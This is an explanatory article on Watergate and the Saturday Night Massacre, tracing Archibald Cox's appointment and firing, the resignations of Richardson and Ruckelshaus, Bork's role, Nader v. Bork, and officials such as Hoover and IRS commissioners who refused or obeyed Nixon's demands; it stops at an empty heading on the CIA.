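# Watergate and the Saturday Night Massacre as a Test of Checks on a President

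## What was Watergate, and who was investigating Nixon?

Watergate was a political scandal in the United States that began with a burglary at the Watergate office complex in Washington in June 1972 and ended with the resignation of President Richard Nixon, a Republican, on 9 August 1974. He is the only American president to have resigned. He was driven out by the effort to hide his staff's connection with the burglars and by a long fight to keep evidence of that effort from investigators. The fight reached a crisis on 20 October 1973 in the Saturday Night Massacre, when the top two officials of the Justice Department left office rather than fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the president, and the third in line fired him.

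By then two separate inquiries were under way. Cox ran a criminal investigation from inside the Justice Department, and a Senate committee under Sam Ervin, a Democrat from North Carolina, held televised hearings. Both inquiries began after the burglars went on trial in January 1973. The Senate set up the hearings by its own vote, and it secured Cox's appointment by making an independent prosecutor a condition of confirming Nixon's new attorney general.

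### The burglary and the cover-up

Early on 17 June 1972, police arrested five men inside the headquarters of the Democratic National Committee. The men were carrying surveillance equipment and more than $3,500 in cash, according to the U.S. Senate's history of its inquiry, *Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities*. One of them, James McCord, was head of security for Nixon's campaign organisation, the Committee to Re-Elect the President. E. Howard Hunt and G. Gordon Liddy, who ran the operation, had earlier belonged to the Plumbers, a White House unit that Nixon's aides formed in 1971 to deal with leaks. In September 1971 the Plumbers had broken into the office of a psychiatrist whose patient, Daniel Ellsberg, had leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War. An honest investigation of the burglars' connections would therefore soon lead to the White House and to this earlier burglary.

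The White House denied any connection, while Nixon and his aides worked to limit the investigation. Six days after the arrests, Nixon approved a proposal from his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, to have the CIA tell the FBI to stay out of the matter. L. Patrick Gray, the FBI's acting director, gave daily updates on the case to John Dean, the White House counsel, and destroyed files from Hunt's safe. The public knew none of this in November 1972, when Nixon won re-election in a landslide.

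Democrats held the majority in both houses of Congress throughout these events, but this did not guarantee an inquiry. Before the 1972 election, Wright Patman, the Democratic chairman of the House Banking Committee, tried to investigate the break-in. He needed subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over evidence, but in October his committee voted against issuing them, with several Democrats joining the Republicans.

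In September 1972 a grand jury indicted Hunt, Liddy and the five men the police had caught. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that hears prosecutors' evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges. Hunt and four of the burglars pleaded guilty the following January, as the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* recounts, and a jury convicted Liddy and McCord. The trial judge, John Sirica, doubted that the whole story had come out and urged the men awaiting sentence to cooperate with the Senate.

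McCord instead wrote to Sirica on 19 March 1973, alleging that government witnesses had lied under oath and that others involved in the operation had not been identified at the trial. Sirica made the letter public in court four days later, at the sentencing. The 1975 report of the Watergate Special Prosecution Force, the office Cox later led, called the letter "explosive", and the events of the following weeks support that description. By the end of April, Gray, Haldeman, the domestic adviser John Ehrlichman and the attorney general, Richard Kleindienst, had resigned, and Nixon had dismissed Dean, who had begun talking to prosecutors. Much of this depended on McCord's decision to write the letter and on Sirica's scepticism.

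### The Ervin committee

The Senate had already started its own inquiry. On 7 February 1973 it voted 77 to 0, with 23 senators not voting, to create a Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities, made up of four Democrats and three Republicans. The committee had subpoena power, a budget of $500,000 and authority to investigate the break-in, any cover-up, and all other illegal or unethical conduct in the 1972 presidential campaign.

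Edward Kennedy had proposed the committee and by custom would have chaired it. But he had presidential ambitions, and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, did not want the inquiry to look like a campaign against Nixon. Mansfield instead chose Ervin, who was 76, had sat on North Carolina's supreme court and, according to the U.S. Senate history, had no ambition to be president.

The committee could expose wrongdoing and recommend new laws, but it could not charge anyone with a crime or remove a president. Removal requires impeachment, which is a formal accusation by a majority of the House of Representatives, and then a trial in the Senate, where conviction takes two thirds of the votes. Democrats had enough House votes to impeach Nixon on their own, but they were well short of two thirds in the Senate and would need Republican votes to remove him.

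### How the Senate got its prosecutor

The Justice Department was responsible for bringing criminal charges, but by May 1973 it was in a poor position to do so. Kleindienst had withdrawn from the case because of his ties to people under suspicion. Henry Petersen of the Criminal Division, the official in charge, had overseen the original investigation, which had produced only seven defendants. Nixon nominated his secretary of defense, Elliot Richardson, to succeed Kleindienst and let him decide whether the case needed a special prosecutor. A special prosecutor is a lawyer from outside the normal chain of command who investigates a case in which the government has a conflict of interest.

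Richardson announced on 7 May that he would appoint a special prosecutor. The next day, Senator Adlai Stevenson of Illinois said he was "encouraged – but not yet satisfied", in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 109* (1973), and submitted a list of powers the prosecutor should have. Some senators threatened to hold up Richardson's confirmation unless he gave the prosecutor "final authority" over the inquiry, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cox to Testify Today in Senate*.

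Richardson made his promises to the Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by James Eastland of Mississippi. This committee is easily confused with the Watergate committee because Ervin sat on both and questioned Richardson at length. The Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Nomination of Elliot L. Richardson to be Attorney General* (1973), records open bargaining. Eastland asked whether a candidate who failed to win the committee's endorsement would serve. Richardson said no, and that he would feel obliged to pick someone else.

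The argument was mostly over whether the prosecutor would have "final" authority, as Stevenson's resolution proposed, or only "full" authority, as Richardson offered. Richardson argued that the attorney general was by law ultimately responsible for everything the department did, and that only a new statute could change that. A statute would take weeks to draft, and grand juries were already hearing evidence. He also saw a constitutional obstacle. Prosecution is an executive function, so a prosecutor who did not answer to the attorney general would have to answer to the president, who might turn out to be a suspect. Congress had taken that route in the 1920s, during the Teapot Dome oil scandal, when it directed the president to appoint special counsel with the Senate's consent.

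Richardson said he would step in only if the prosecutor was egregiously wrong, arbitrary or capricious. Philip Hart, a Democrat from Michigan, asked who would decide what counted as arbitrary, and Richardson conceded that he himself would. Hart worried more that if the evidence cleared Nixon, the public would hardly believe it from Nixon's own attorney general. He said he would want to see the terms in writing before taking responsibility for confirming anyone.

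The committee also printed a newspaper article by Paul Bator, a law professor who agreed with Richardson that Congress probably could not create a prosecutor wholly outside the executive branch. Bator thought the best guarantee of independence was the prosecutor's ability to tell the public that the president was interfering. Cox came close to doing this five months later, at a news conference a few hours before his dismissal.

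### Cox and his charter

Richardson announced on 18 May that he had chosen Cox as Watergate prosecutor. Shapiro reported that day in *Cox Named Watergate Prosecutor* that Cox taught law at Harvard and had been solicitor general, the government's advocate before the Supreme Court, under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. The Harvard Crimson reported that Cox told the Judiciary Committee on 21 May that he had all the power anyone could ask for. The Senate confirmed Richardson, and Cox took his oath on 25 May.

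Cox's powers came from a charter that Richardson negotiated with the senators and issued as a Justice Department regulation. From the start, it covered the break-in, any offence arising from the 1972 election that Cox thought he should take on, and allegations against Nixon himself, the White House staff or presidential appointees. Richardson could assign him further matters if Cox agreed.

The charter also dealt with executive privilege, a president's claim that he can withhold communications with his advisers from courts and Congress. Justice Department lawyers would ordinarily defend such a claim, but the charter gave Cox, who worked in the same department, sole responsibility for deciding whether to contest it. He could also hire his own staff and decide how much to tell the attorney general. He still needed the attorney general's approval to seek immunity for a witness, because a statute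 required it. Richardson agreed not to "countermand or interfere with" Cox's decisions.

The charter said Cox would not be removed "except for extraordinary improprieties on his part." He would serve until he judged the work complete, or until a date that he and the attorney general both accepted. Compared with Richardson's opening position at the hearings, this looks like a gain for the senators. Richardson had first reserved a right to step in when he found the prosecutor arbitrary, which is a test of judgement. He ended up accepting a test of misconduct, close to the "malfeasance in office" in Stevenson's resolution. Richardson prevailed on the question of the prosecutor's authority, which the charter describes as "full".

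In *Nader v. Bork*, federal judge Gesell (1973) later treated the charter as binding on the Justice Department while it remained in force, because a regulation issued under a statute has the force of law. The assurances to the senators had no legal effect. Congress had not passed a law to protect the prosecutor or made his post subject to Senate confirmation. Cox's security therefore depended on a regulation the department had written for itself, and on whether the department's head would honour it.

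### From testimony to tapes

Cox first clashed with the other investigators, the Ervin committee, over its plan to compel testimony by granting witnesses immunity. Prosecutors could not then use that testimony, or anything it led them to, against the same witnesses. Cox feared that immunity would wreck later trials and that televised hearings would prejudice juries. He asked the committee to postpone its hearings, but it refused. He asked Sirica to bar broadcasters while immunised witnesses testified, but Sirica found that he had no power to impose such terms on Congress. Before two of the witnesses testified, Cox tried to protect his cases by depositing the evidence he already held against them with the court under seal.

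He was probably lucky that he failed to get the hearings delayed. The Watergate Special Prosecution Force later concluded that the hearings had built up public and congressional support for its work, and that this support did much to force its revival after Nixon tried to abolish it. The judgement carries some weight because the office itself had sought the delay.

In June, Dean told the Ervin committee that Nixon had approved plans to hide the White House's connection to the break-in. Nixon maintained that he had known nothing about the burglary. Dean's testimony was hard to rely on because he had taken part in the cover-up, faced prosecution, and had good reason to spread the blame to his superiors. Without other evidence, senators and jurors would have had to decide which of the two men they trusted more.

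Then Alexander Butterfield, a former White House aide, told the committee's staff on 13 July, and the public on 16 July, that Nixon had installed a hidden system in 1971 that recorded his meetings and telephone calls. Dean had testified about conversations with the president, and the tapes could now show which man was telling the truth. The dispute shifted from whom to believe to who had the right to hear the tapes, which Nixon still held.

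Nixon had the recorders disconnected on 18 July and refused to give up the tapes, citing executive privilege. Cox first asked for them without success, then issued a subpoena on the grand jury's behalf on 23 July for the tapes, notes and memoranda of nine conversations. His charter gave him sole authority to decide whether to contest the privilege claim, and he lost his job in October because he insisted on pursuing the challenge.

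### Timeline

- 17 June 1972: Police arrest five men at the Democratic headquarters in the Watergate complex.
- 15 September 1972: A grand jury indicts the five, with Hunt and Liddy.
- 7 November 1972: Nixon wins re-election.
- 7 February 1973: The Senate creates the Ervin committee by 77 votes to 0.
- 23 March 1973: Sirica makes McCord's letter public.
- 30 April 1973: Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Kleindienst resign, and Nixon dismisses Dean.
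- 17 May 1973: The Ervin committee opens its televised hearings.
- 25 May 1973: Cox takes office as special prosecutor.
- 16 July 1973: Butterfield reveals the taping system in public.
- 23 July 1973: Cox subpoenas recordings of nine conversations.
- 12 October 1973: A federal appeals court rules against Nixon on the subpoena.
- 20 October 1973: Nixon has Cox fired in the Saturday Night Massacre.
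- 5 November 1973: Leon Jaworski takes office as the new special prosecutor.
- 1 March 1974: A grand jury indicts seven of Nixon's former aides.
- 24 July 1974: The Supreme Court orders Nixon to surrender further tapes.
- 27 to 30 July 1974: The House Judiciary Committee approves three articles of impeachment.
- 9 August 1974: Nixon resigns before the full House can vote.

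## How was the special prosecutor fired, and why did the investigation go on?

Nixon had until Friday 19 October 1973 to ask the Supreme Court to overturn the appeals court's ruling on the nine tapes. He let the deadline pass and announced a compromise instead. By the following night Cox had been fired, and the attorney general and his deputy were also out of office. Three days later Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes. By early November a new prosecutor was running the investigation with Cox's staff, and he had better protection against dismissal than Cox had.

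### The Stennis offer

Under the compromise, Nixon would prepare a summary of the nine conversations, and John Stennis, a Democratic senator from Mississippi, would listen to the tapes to confirm that the summary was accurate. Cox and the grand jury would get the summary instead of the tapes. Stennis was an odd choice because he was hard of hearing. The more serious problem was that Nixon's lawyer, Charles Alan Wright, added a condition that Cox stop seeking White House tapes altogether.

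Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader and Nixon's new choice for vice president, called the plan "eminently sensible" in his *Statement by Vice President-Designate Gerald R. Ford* (1973) and said that Ervin and Howard Baker, a Republican on the Watergate committee, had agreed to it. Nixon defended the plan the next week at a news conference, transcribed in The American Presidency Project's *The Situation in the Middle East*, and said that Richardson had also approved it and only Cox had rejected it.

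Nixon's account left out the ban on further requests. Ruckelshaus, who was Richardson's deputy at the time, said in his speech *Remembering Watergate* (2009) that Richardson had worked for a compromise over the nine tapes but thought the ban unreasonable and never agreed to put it to Cox. On Friday evening Nixon sent Richardson a letter directing him to tell Cox "to make no further attempts by judicial process" to obtain records of presidential conversations. Richardson telephoned Cox and read him the words but said he was not giving the order himself.

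Cox explained his refusal at a news conference on Saturday. The Watergate Special Prosecution Force later listed his reasons: edited summaries would probably not be admissible as evidence at a trial, he could not investigate thoroughly if he gave up the right to seek more tapes, and the order broke Richardson's promise of independence. Cox also said, in remarks recorded by Reuters (1973), that if he acquiesced "even once", he would find himself deciding that the next confrontation wasn't worth it either.

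The ban would also have come at a bad time for his cases. Dean pleaded guilty on the same Friday and agreed to tell the prosecutors what he knew, which gave them a new reason to look for recordings that might confirm his account.

According to The Harvard Crimson, Nixon expected Cox to resign quietly, as Cox had once done under President Truman. Ruckelshaus came to believe that Nixon had wanted Cox gone all along, by resignation or dismissal, because the tapes incriminated the president. He was inferring Nixon's motive, but the recordings released in 1974 fit that inference well.

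### The orders to Richardson and Ruckelshaus

Richardson had not always taken Cox's side. Over the summer he had relayed White House complaints that Cox was exceeding his charter, for instance by looking into how Nixon had paid for his two homes. In July he suggested that the Justice Department's Criminal Division screen allegations before Cox saw them, and in August he proposed a narrower charter. Cox rejected both, and Richardson did not overrule him.

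On Monday 15 October Richardson told Ruckelshaus that Nixon wanted to fire Cox. Ruckelshaus told him not to worry, because Nixon would never do it and "the American people won't tolerate it." He later said he had been right about the public but wrong about Nixon.

Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, telephoned Richardson with the order soon after Cox's news conference. Richardson asked to see Nixon and went to the White House that afternoon. Israel had been at war with Egypt and Syria for two weeks, and Nixon asked Richardson to fire Cox at once but delay his own resignation for a week, until the crisis had eased. This exchange appears in a Justice Department chronology in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Robert Bork Nomination* (1987). Officials compiled the chronology to help Bork through his Supreme Court confirmation, so its judgements favour him, but it cites sources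 for most events and notes where those sources conflict.

Richardson refused to fire Cox and resigned. The White House released his resignation letter with Nixon's reply, the *Letter Accepting the Resignation of Elliot L. Richardson as Attorney General* (1973). Richardson wrote that he had made "firm and repeated commitments" to the Senate about the prosecutor's independence and could not fire Cox without breaking them. He did not call the order illegal, and he told Nixon that he fully respected the president's reasons for wanting Cox dismissed.

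Haig called Ruckelshaus next. Ruckelshaus had been deputy attorney general for only 23 days, but earlier in the year he had overseen the Watergate investigation as acting director of the FBI, and it had convinced him that Nixon was heavily involved in the cover-up. He told Haig that Cox had done nothing wrong. The charter allowed dismissal only for extraordinary improprieties, and Ruckelshaus had endorsed those terms at his confirmation hearing. Haig brought up the war, suggested that Ruckelshaus fire Cox now and resign the next week if he still felt troubled, and reminded him that this was an order from his commander in chief. Ruckelshaus replied that he would wait a week to resign if Nixon would wait a week to fire Cox. Haig then asked whether Bork was around.

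Ruckelshaus did not think officials should resign whenever they lose an argument. A president "was elected and you were not", he said in 2009, and his appointees owe him loyalty. But he thought they should also have lines they will not cross, even if they can't say in advance where those lines are, and firing Cox was far past his.

### Why Bork complied

Robert Bork, the solicitor general, was the last official in the Justice Department's line of succession. He had taken no part in the negotiations over the tapes and had promised the senators nothing about a special prosecutor.

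Bork argued that Nixon could order Cox's dismissal because Cox was an employee of the executive branch and Congress had passed no law limiting the president's power to dismiss him. Bork saw himself as exercising a power that belonged to Nixon. According to the Justice Department's narrative of the meeting in Richardson's office, everyone there seemed to agree that the power existed. Nixon said afterwards that even Cox and Richardson had conceded it.

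The weak point in the argument was the charter, a regulation that was still in force that Saturday. Reporters asked Bork about this four days later. He answered that he had obviously amended the regulation when he, as acting attorney general, fired Cox, and that to argue otherwise was a "legalism".

Bork chose to fire Cox for practical reasons, though his power to do so did not oblige him to use it. Nobody was left in the line of succession after him, and he expected that if he refused, the White House would keep looking until it found someone who would sign. Calabresi (2013), a law professor and former clerk of Bork's, writes that Bork, Richardson and Ruckelshaus all feared that Nixon would install a White House lawyer such as Fred Buzhardt as acting attorney general, and that Buzhardt might end the entire investigation. Ruckelshaus was less definite in 2009, saying only that it was unclear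 what would have happened. A third refusal would have embarrassed Nixon further and might have delayed him, but it might also have removed the official who later shielded Cox's staff. There is no way to know which effect would have been larger.

Bork first proposed to fire Cox and then resign, so that nobody could think he had done it to save his job. Richardson and Ruckelshaus talked him out of resigning because they feared that many others would follow and leave the department without leadership. Accounts differ on whether they also pressed him to carry out the order. Ruckelshaus recalled that they urged him to comply if his conscience allowed it, because they worried about the stability of the government. Bork told the Senate in 1973 that they had not urged him either way.

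Richardson and Ruckelshaus gave up their posts rather than fire Cox, yet both were willing to see Bork do it, perhaps because they thought Cox's dismissal was certain by then. Richardson reportedly told Bork that "somebody has got to do it" and that Cox was going to be fired anyway. Richardson objected because firing Cox would break a promise he had made, and Bork had made no such promise. This reasoning fits Ruckelshaus less well, since he had told Haig that Nixon was fundamentally wrong to move against Cox at all.

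Bork went to the White House and signed a dismissal letter that a White House lawyer had drafted. In his written order to Bork, the *Letter Directing the Acting Attorney General To Discharge the Director* (1973), Nixon argued that the government "cannot function if employees of the Executive Branch are free to ignore" a president's instructions. He accused Cox only of disobedience. He told Bork to return the special prosecutor's work to the Justice Department, which he expected to carry on the investigations "with full vigor".

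Critics later asked whether Bork had acted for a reward. According to the ABA Journal's *Bork's posthumous book tells of Nixon's promise after Saturday Night Massacre*, Bork wrote in his memoir that Nixon promised him the next vacant Supreme Court seat, but made the promise only after Bork had complied. Bork testified in 1973 that Haig did not raise the subject on the day of the firing, though Haig had mentioned the Court to him months earlier. This does not establish that Bork acted for a reward, and his wish to resign immediately afterwards is evidence against that claim.

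### Did Ruckelshaus resign, or did Nixon fire him?

Ruckelshaus lost his office because he refused the order to fire the special prosecutor, but accounts differ on whether he resigned or was fired. Ronald Ziegler, the White House press secretary, announced the departures at about half past eight on Saturday evening. He said that Richardson had resigned and that Nixon had fired Ruckelshaus, according to an Associated Press report in the Southern Illinoisan, *Watergate task force abolished* (1973). But in his letter to Bork, released the same day, Nixon said he had accepted both men's resignations, and he repeated this at his news conference the following week. Ruckelshaus had sent his resignation to the White House at the same time as Richardson and supposed that Nixon had at first declined to accept it. In his speech he said that he claimed to have resigned or been fired "depending on the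 audience." The Watergate Special Prosecution Force and the court in *Nader v. Bork* both describe him as dismissed.

### What the refusals changed

The refusals kept Cox in his job for a few hours at most, but they changed how his dismissal looked. If Richardson had signed the letter, Nixon could have presented the firing as a respected attorney general's decision to apply the terms of Cox's appointment. Instead, Nixon had to put his own name to the order, and his press secretary had to explain in a single announcement why the Justice Department had lost its two most senior officials.

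Western Union's Washington office counted a record 71,000 telegrams about the firing in the first 36 hours. Andrews (2013), in *What Was the Saturday Night Massacre?*, gives a more cautious total of over 50,000 and reports that 21 members of Congress introduced resolutions calling for Nixon's impeachment. By another count, there were at least 22 impeachment resolutions and a dozen more measures calling for a new special prosecutor. The Congressional Record (1973) lists some milder proposals, including one to censure Nixon without ruling out impeachment and another to have the House Judiciary Committee compile the evidence for and against him.

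Public opinion was more divided than the telegrams suggest. The senders were not a random sample of Americans, and most of them were angry. Oliver Quayle's poll for NBC News found 44% of Americans in favour of impeaching Nixon, 43% against and 13% undecided. This was the first time that supporters had outnumbered opponents, but their one-point lead was within the sampling error of 2 to 3 points.

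The refusals were only part of the reason for this response. Cox had made his case at a news conference hours before he was fired, and that night he issued a statement saying that Congress and the people must now decide whether theirs would remain "a government of laws and not of men". Nixon also appeared to be defying a court. Harry Kelly of the Chicago Tribune reported that Republican leaders had warned Nixon beforehand that appearing to do so would greatly increase the risk of impeachment. The public learned of the refusals, Cox's news conference and the unresolved court order within about a day, and the polls and telegrams don't show how much each contributed.

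### Why Nixon gave up the first tapes

On Tuesday 23 October, Wright told Judge Sirica that Nixon would comply "in all respects" with the order to produce the nine recordings. Haig described the public reaction as a "firestorm", and the Watergate Special Prosecution Force attributed Nixon's reversal to that reaction and to the talk of impeachment in Congress.

Nixon's legal position had also become very weak. The subpoena came from the grand jury, so firing Cox did not cancel it. The appeals court's order still stood, and Nixon had let the deadline for appealing to the Supreme Court pass. His attempt to get around the order with the Stennis plan had failed. He now had to obey the courts or openly defy them while members of the House were drafting impeachment resolutions.

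Nixon made only limited concessions. On 26 October he said that the acting attorney general would appoint a new special prosecutor, who would have independence and the "total cooperation" of the executive branch. When asked about further presidential documents, he said he would not give the prosecutor any that involved conversations with the president. He offered to supply information from them instead, which was close to what Cox had rejected. He did not forbid the new prosecutor to go to court, though he said he did not expect that to be necessary.

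### How the staff and the files survived

On Saturday night it was not clear that the investigation would survive, though the danger lasted only a few days. Haig cited reports that documents were leaving the prosecutors' offices and, with Bork's agreement, had the FBI seal the offices. Agents also occupied the offices of Richardson and Ruckelshaus. Cox's staff learned that they now worked for the Criminal Division under Henry Petersen, who had supervised the original, much criticised investigation.

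Several of Bork's decisions then helped the investigation continue. According to a 1975 Newsweek report cited in the Justice Department chronology, Haig told Bork to fire three of Cox's senior lawyers, Richard Ben-Veniste, Philip Lacovara and Henry Ruth. Bork refused because this would have caused a long delay and subverted justice. He called Lacovara that night to say that the staff would stay on as Justice Department employees, and on Sunday he replaced the FBI agents with the department's own guards. When he met Lacovara and Ruth, he told them to carry on as before and that they could still go to court for evidence. He had an interest in their success because, as he told them, people would accuse him of having sabotaged the prosecutions if they lost their cases.

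The lawyers were angry and had little reason to trust these assurances. Lacovara and Ruth objected that Petersen would probably be a witness in some of their cases. But after several meetings, the staff decided to keep working for the time being. They had much to lose by quitting, since Dean and three others had already pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate.

The courts gave the prosecutors some protection that did not depend on Bork. At the staff's request, Sirica restricted access to the files and barred anyone from removing them. The grand juries also kept sitting, because they belonged to the court and Nixon could not dismiss them. The prosecutors were back before them on Tuesday as scheduled. The original Watergate grand jury was close to the end of its normal 18-month term, and Congress passed a special law in December to extend it.

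Calabresi concludes that Bork saved the Justice Department and saw the investigation through. Bork did keep the staff together when losing them would have set the cases back by months. But he also issued an order on 23 October that abolished the special prosecutor's office, and Nixon's instructions to him had included no plan to replace Cox. Cox was replaced only because of the public reaction. Bork's decisions do more to explain why the investigation was still in working order when the new prosecutor arrived than why one was appointed.

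### Jaworski and his charter

Bork announced Leon Jaworski's appointment on 1 November. Jaworski, a former president of the American Bar Association who had prosecuted Nazi war crimes, took office four days later. Bork testified that he chose Jaworski after going through a list of about 55 names that Richardson had compiled, then proposed him to the White House. According to a different account in the Justice Department chronology, Haig suggested several candidates and telephoned Jaworski himself, and Bork agreed to the choice at the end. Jaworski declined at first, and he had the impression that Haig was in charge.

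If Haig did lead the search, Nixon's own chief of staff helped choose the man who would investigate Nixon. The terms of the job therefore mattered a great deal. Jaworski received the same powers and the same protection against dismissal as Cox.

The new charter added one safeguard, which barred Nixon from having Jaworski dismissed, even for an extraordinary impropriety, without a "consensus" in favour among eight members of Congress. They were the majority and minority leaders of the House and Senate, and the chairman and senior minority member of each chamber's Judiciary Committee. A later amendment applied the same condition to narrowing Jaworski's jurisdiction.

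Bork told the Senate that the requirement meant approval by six of the eight. Four of the eight were Democrats and four were Republicans, so on Bork's reading Nixon would have needed at least two Democrats to agree. He would also have had to ask them before acting. Cox had been fired between a Saturday news conference and that evening's announcement, and Congress heard about it afterwards.

Jaworski's independence also rested on less formal commitments. Nixon's nominee for attorney general, Senator William Saxbe of Ohio, testified that he had accepted the post only on condition that Jaworski remain independent. Jaworski promised to tell the Judiciary Committees if anyone challenged his independence, and he kept that promise in 1974 when Nixon's lawyers argued that he had no authority to take the president to court.

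### *Nader v. Bork*

By then the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and three members of Congress, Senator Frank Moss and Representatives Jerome Waldie and Bella Abzug, had challenged the firing in court. They asked Judge Gesell to declare it illegal and order Cox's reinstatement.

Gesell dismissed Nader from the case because Nader had no legal right to pursue the claim. He let the three legislators stay because Congress was considering both impeachment and new laws to protect the prosecutor, and a ruling on whether the firing was lawful would bear on that work. Bork's lawyers argued that the dispute was over now that Jaworski was in office. Gesell disagreed, since the government could fire Jaworski in the same way if he "presses too hard".

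On 14 November Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled that Bork had broken the law by firing Cox. Attorney General Richardson, not Nixon, had appointed Cox under powers granted by statute, and without the charter he could have fired him at any time for any reason. But Richardson had limited his own power by issuing the charter as a regulation, which allowed Cox to be removed only for extraordinary impropriety. The Supreme Court had held in two earlier cases that a department may not break its own rules to dismiss an official, and Bork's side admitted that Cox had committed no such impropriety.

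Bork also argued that even if the dismissal on 20 October had not removed Cox, cancelling the regulation had. He had cancelled it on 23 October, with effect from 21 October. Gesell rejected this argument on two grounds. First, the charter let the special prosecutor decide or agree when his work would end, so the department could not abolish the office without his consent. Second, a department may not revoke a regulation arbitrarily, and Bork had reinstated this one in almost identical form less than three weeks later. Gesell called the cancellation and reinstatement "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox while keeping his office.

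The second ground is more persuasive. The first would let one attorney general bind all his successors by regulation, and Gesell gave little argument for it beyond saying that he saw no reason why not. But Bork's theory that the firing itself amended the rule is worse, because a rule protects nobody if an official can break it and then call the breach an amendment.

Cox did not get his job back. Gesell refused to order it because Cox had not joined the lawsuit or asked to return, and had announced that he was going back to teach at Harvard. Jaworski was also already at work, and reinstating Cox would have halted the investigation until Cox resumed control. The plaintiffs won only a declaration that the dismissal was illegal. It came 25 days after the firing and, as the decision of a single trial judge, did not bind other courts. In practice it served as a warning, since Jaworski's charter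 was nearly the same as the one Bork had violated.

By late October, 53 senators, a majority, were sponsoring a measure to let Sirica appoint a prosecutor from outside the executive branch. Gesell called the idea "most unfortunate" because he thought courts should not supervise prosecutions they would later have to judge. Sirica opposed it too. Gesell told Congress that it could instead protect the existing office by statute. Jaworski said he would welcome such a law but was satisfied with the assurances he had, and Congress let the bills drop. When Jaworski went to court for more tapes the following spring, his position still rested on a Justice Department regulation.

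## Which other officials refused Nixon, and which obeyed?

Richardson and Ruckelshaus refused Nixon in public and lost their jobs for it. Other officials had already refused him in private, and the country learned of it only when Congress investigated. Between 1970 and 1973, the director of the FBI, the head of the tax service and the deputy director of the CIA each blocked something the White House wanted, though all three had also gone along with something else. The acting head of the FBI and the Justice Department official in charge of the Watergate case gave the White House much of what it asked for.

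### Hoover and the Huston Plan

In June 1970 Nixon asked the heads of four intelligence agencies how they could collect more information about antiwar protesters and other domestic radicals. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, picked the most extreme options from their report. The resulting Huston Plan would have let the agencies open Americans' international mail, monitor their international communications and break into dissenters' homes. Nixon approved the plan even though the agencies' report had warned that opening mail was illegal, and Huston sent out the instructions on 23 July.

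J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the FBI since 1924, "went through the ceiling", one of his assistants recalled in the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), which came from a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies. Hoover took the plan to Attorney General John Mitchell, who had never heard of it. Hoover then objected in writing but did not refuse. He wrote that the FBI would carry out the plan if Mitchell told it to, and would ask for specific authorization in individual cases. Mitchell spoke to Nixon on 27 July, and the White House recalled the plan the same day.

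Hoover was asking someone senior to take responsibility. Huston had signed the instructions, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and his assistant agreed that Nixon and Haldeman "didn't have the guts" to sign them.

Mitchell testified in 1975 that he had told Nixon the proposals were against the country's interests. By then a jury had convicted Mitchell for his part in the Watergate cover-up, so he had a reason to make himself look better. Nixon recalled Mitchell giving less principled reasons, saying that Hoover feared press criticism and that the risk of exposure outweighed the benefit. Hoover was also protecting his authority. He had cut formal ties with the CIA that spring, and the plan would have put him on a permanent committee where the other agencies could outvote him. The army's representative also opposed the plan, but he later admitted that the army would have resisted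 far less if it had not been facing Senate hearings on its surveillance of civilians.

Nixon's withdrawal of the plan stopped less surveillance than it seemed to. Agencies independent enough to resist a president could also break the law without telling him. The CIA was already opening mail when it asked Nixon to authorise the practice, but it hid this from him and kept doing so afterwards. The FBI lowered the minimum age for its campus informants. Mitchell now had a document implying that agencies had broken the law, but he did not investigate. Hoover's assistant William Sullivan testified that he had never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful.

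Hoover had obeyed Nixon before. From 1969 the FBI tapped the telephones of at least 17 government employees and journalists on Nixon's authority, and Alexander Haig, then a colonel, told the bureau to keep the taps out of its regular index. Hoover insisted on ending the last of them in February 1971, when he was about to testify to a House subcommittee. The House Judiciary Committee's *Impeachment of Richard M. Nixon, President of the United States* (1974) includes Ruckelshaus's explanation that Hoover routinely dropped taps before such appearances so that he could report a low number.

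### The tax service and the enemies list

Randolph Thrower, Nixon's first Internal Revenue Service (IRS) commissioner, resisted White House requests for politically motivated audits, and Nixon got rid of him in 1971. Tax Notes quotes Nixon on tape demanding a successor who would "go after our enemies and not go after our friends". Mitchell recommended Johnnie Walters, a tax lawyer at the Justice Department, as "the guy who would cooperate". According to Government Executive's *Nixon Sought IRS as Weapon* (1997), Walters said much later that he learned of these expectations only after taking the job.

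On 11 September 1972 Dean gave Walters one of several lists of Nixon's supposed enemies. It named 575 people who worked for George McGovern, Nixon's Democratic opponent, or had given him money. Dean wanted the IRS to investigate them in a way that would "not cause ripples". Walters replied that this would be disastrous and would make Watergate look like a "Sunday School picnic". Two days later he and his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, agreed to do nothing. Dean raised 50 to 70 of the names again on 25 September, without success. Walters locked the list in his safe and gave it to congressional investigators the following year.

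This refusal is unusually well documented. Walters described it in an affidavit, and Dean confirmed it under oath. In a conversation taped on 15 September and transcribed by the Nixon Library, Dean warned Nixon that Shultz might come to see him about it. Nixon said that Walters would be out after the election and that he didn't want Shultz "ever raising a question". Walters left on 30 April 1973, though Shultz had wanted him to stay.

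Walters had partly given in to White House pressure a month before he saw the list. Ehrlichman wanted the IRS to question Lawrence O'Brien, the Democratic Party's chairman, about his taxes. IRS policy was to leave politically sensitive people alone until after an election, but the agency interviewed O'Brien in mid-August. Walters and Shultz then told Ehrlichman that they could do no more. Ehrlichman complained of "foot dragging tactics", and Walters told Shultz that he would give up his job whenever Shultz wanted.

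Edwards writes that a 1973 congressional investigation found the IRS had not harassed anyone on the longest enemies list. Walters could keep the agency from acting on the list, but he could not control everyone who worked there. Time's *More Evidence* reported that Dean and other White House aides often got tax information from an assistant commissioner, Vernon Acree. In March 1973 Dean told Nixon that he had sources at the IRS and didn't "have to fool around with Johnnie Walters".

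### The CIA's two weeks of cooperation

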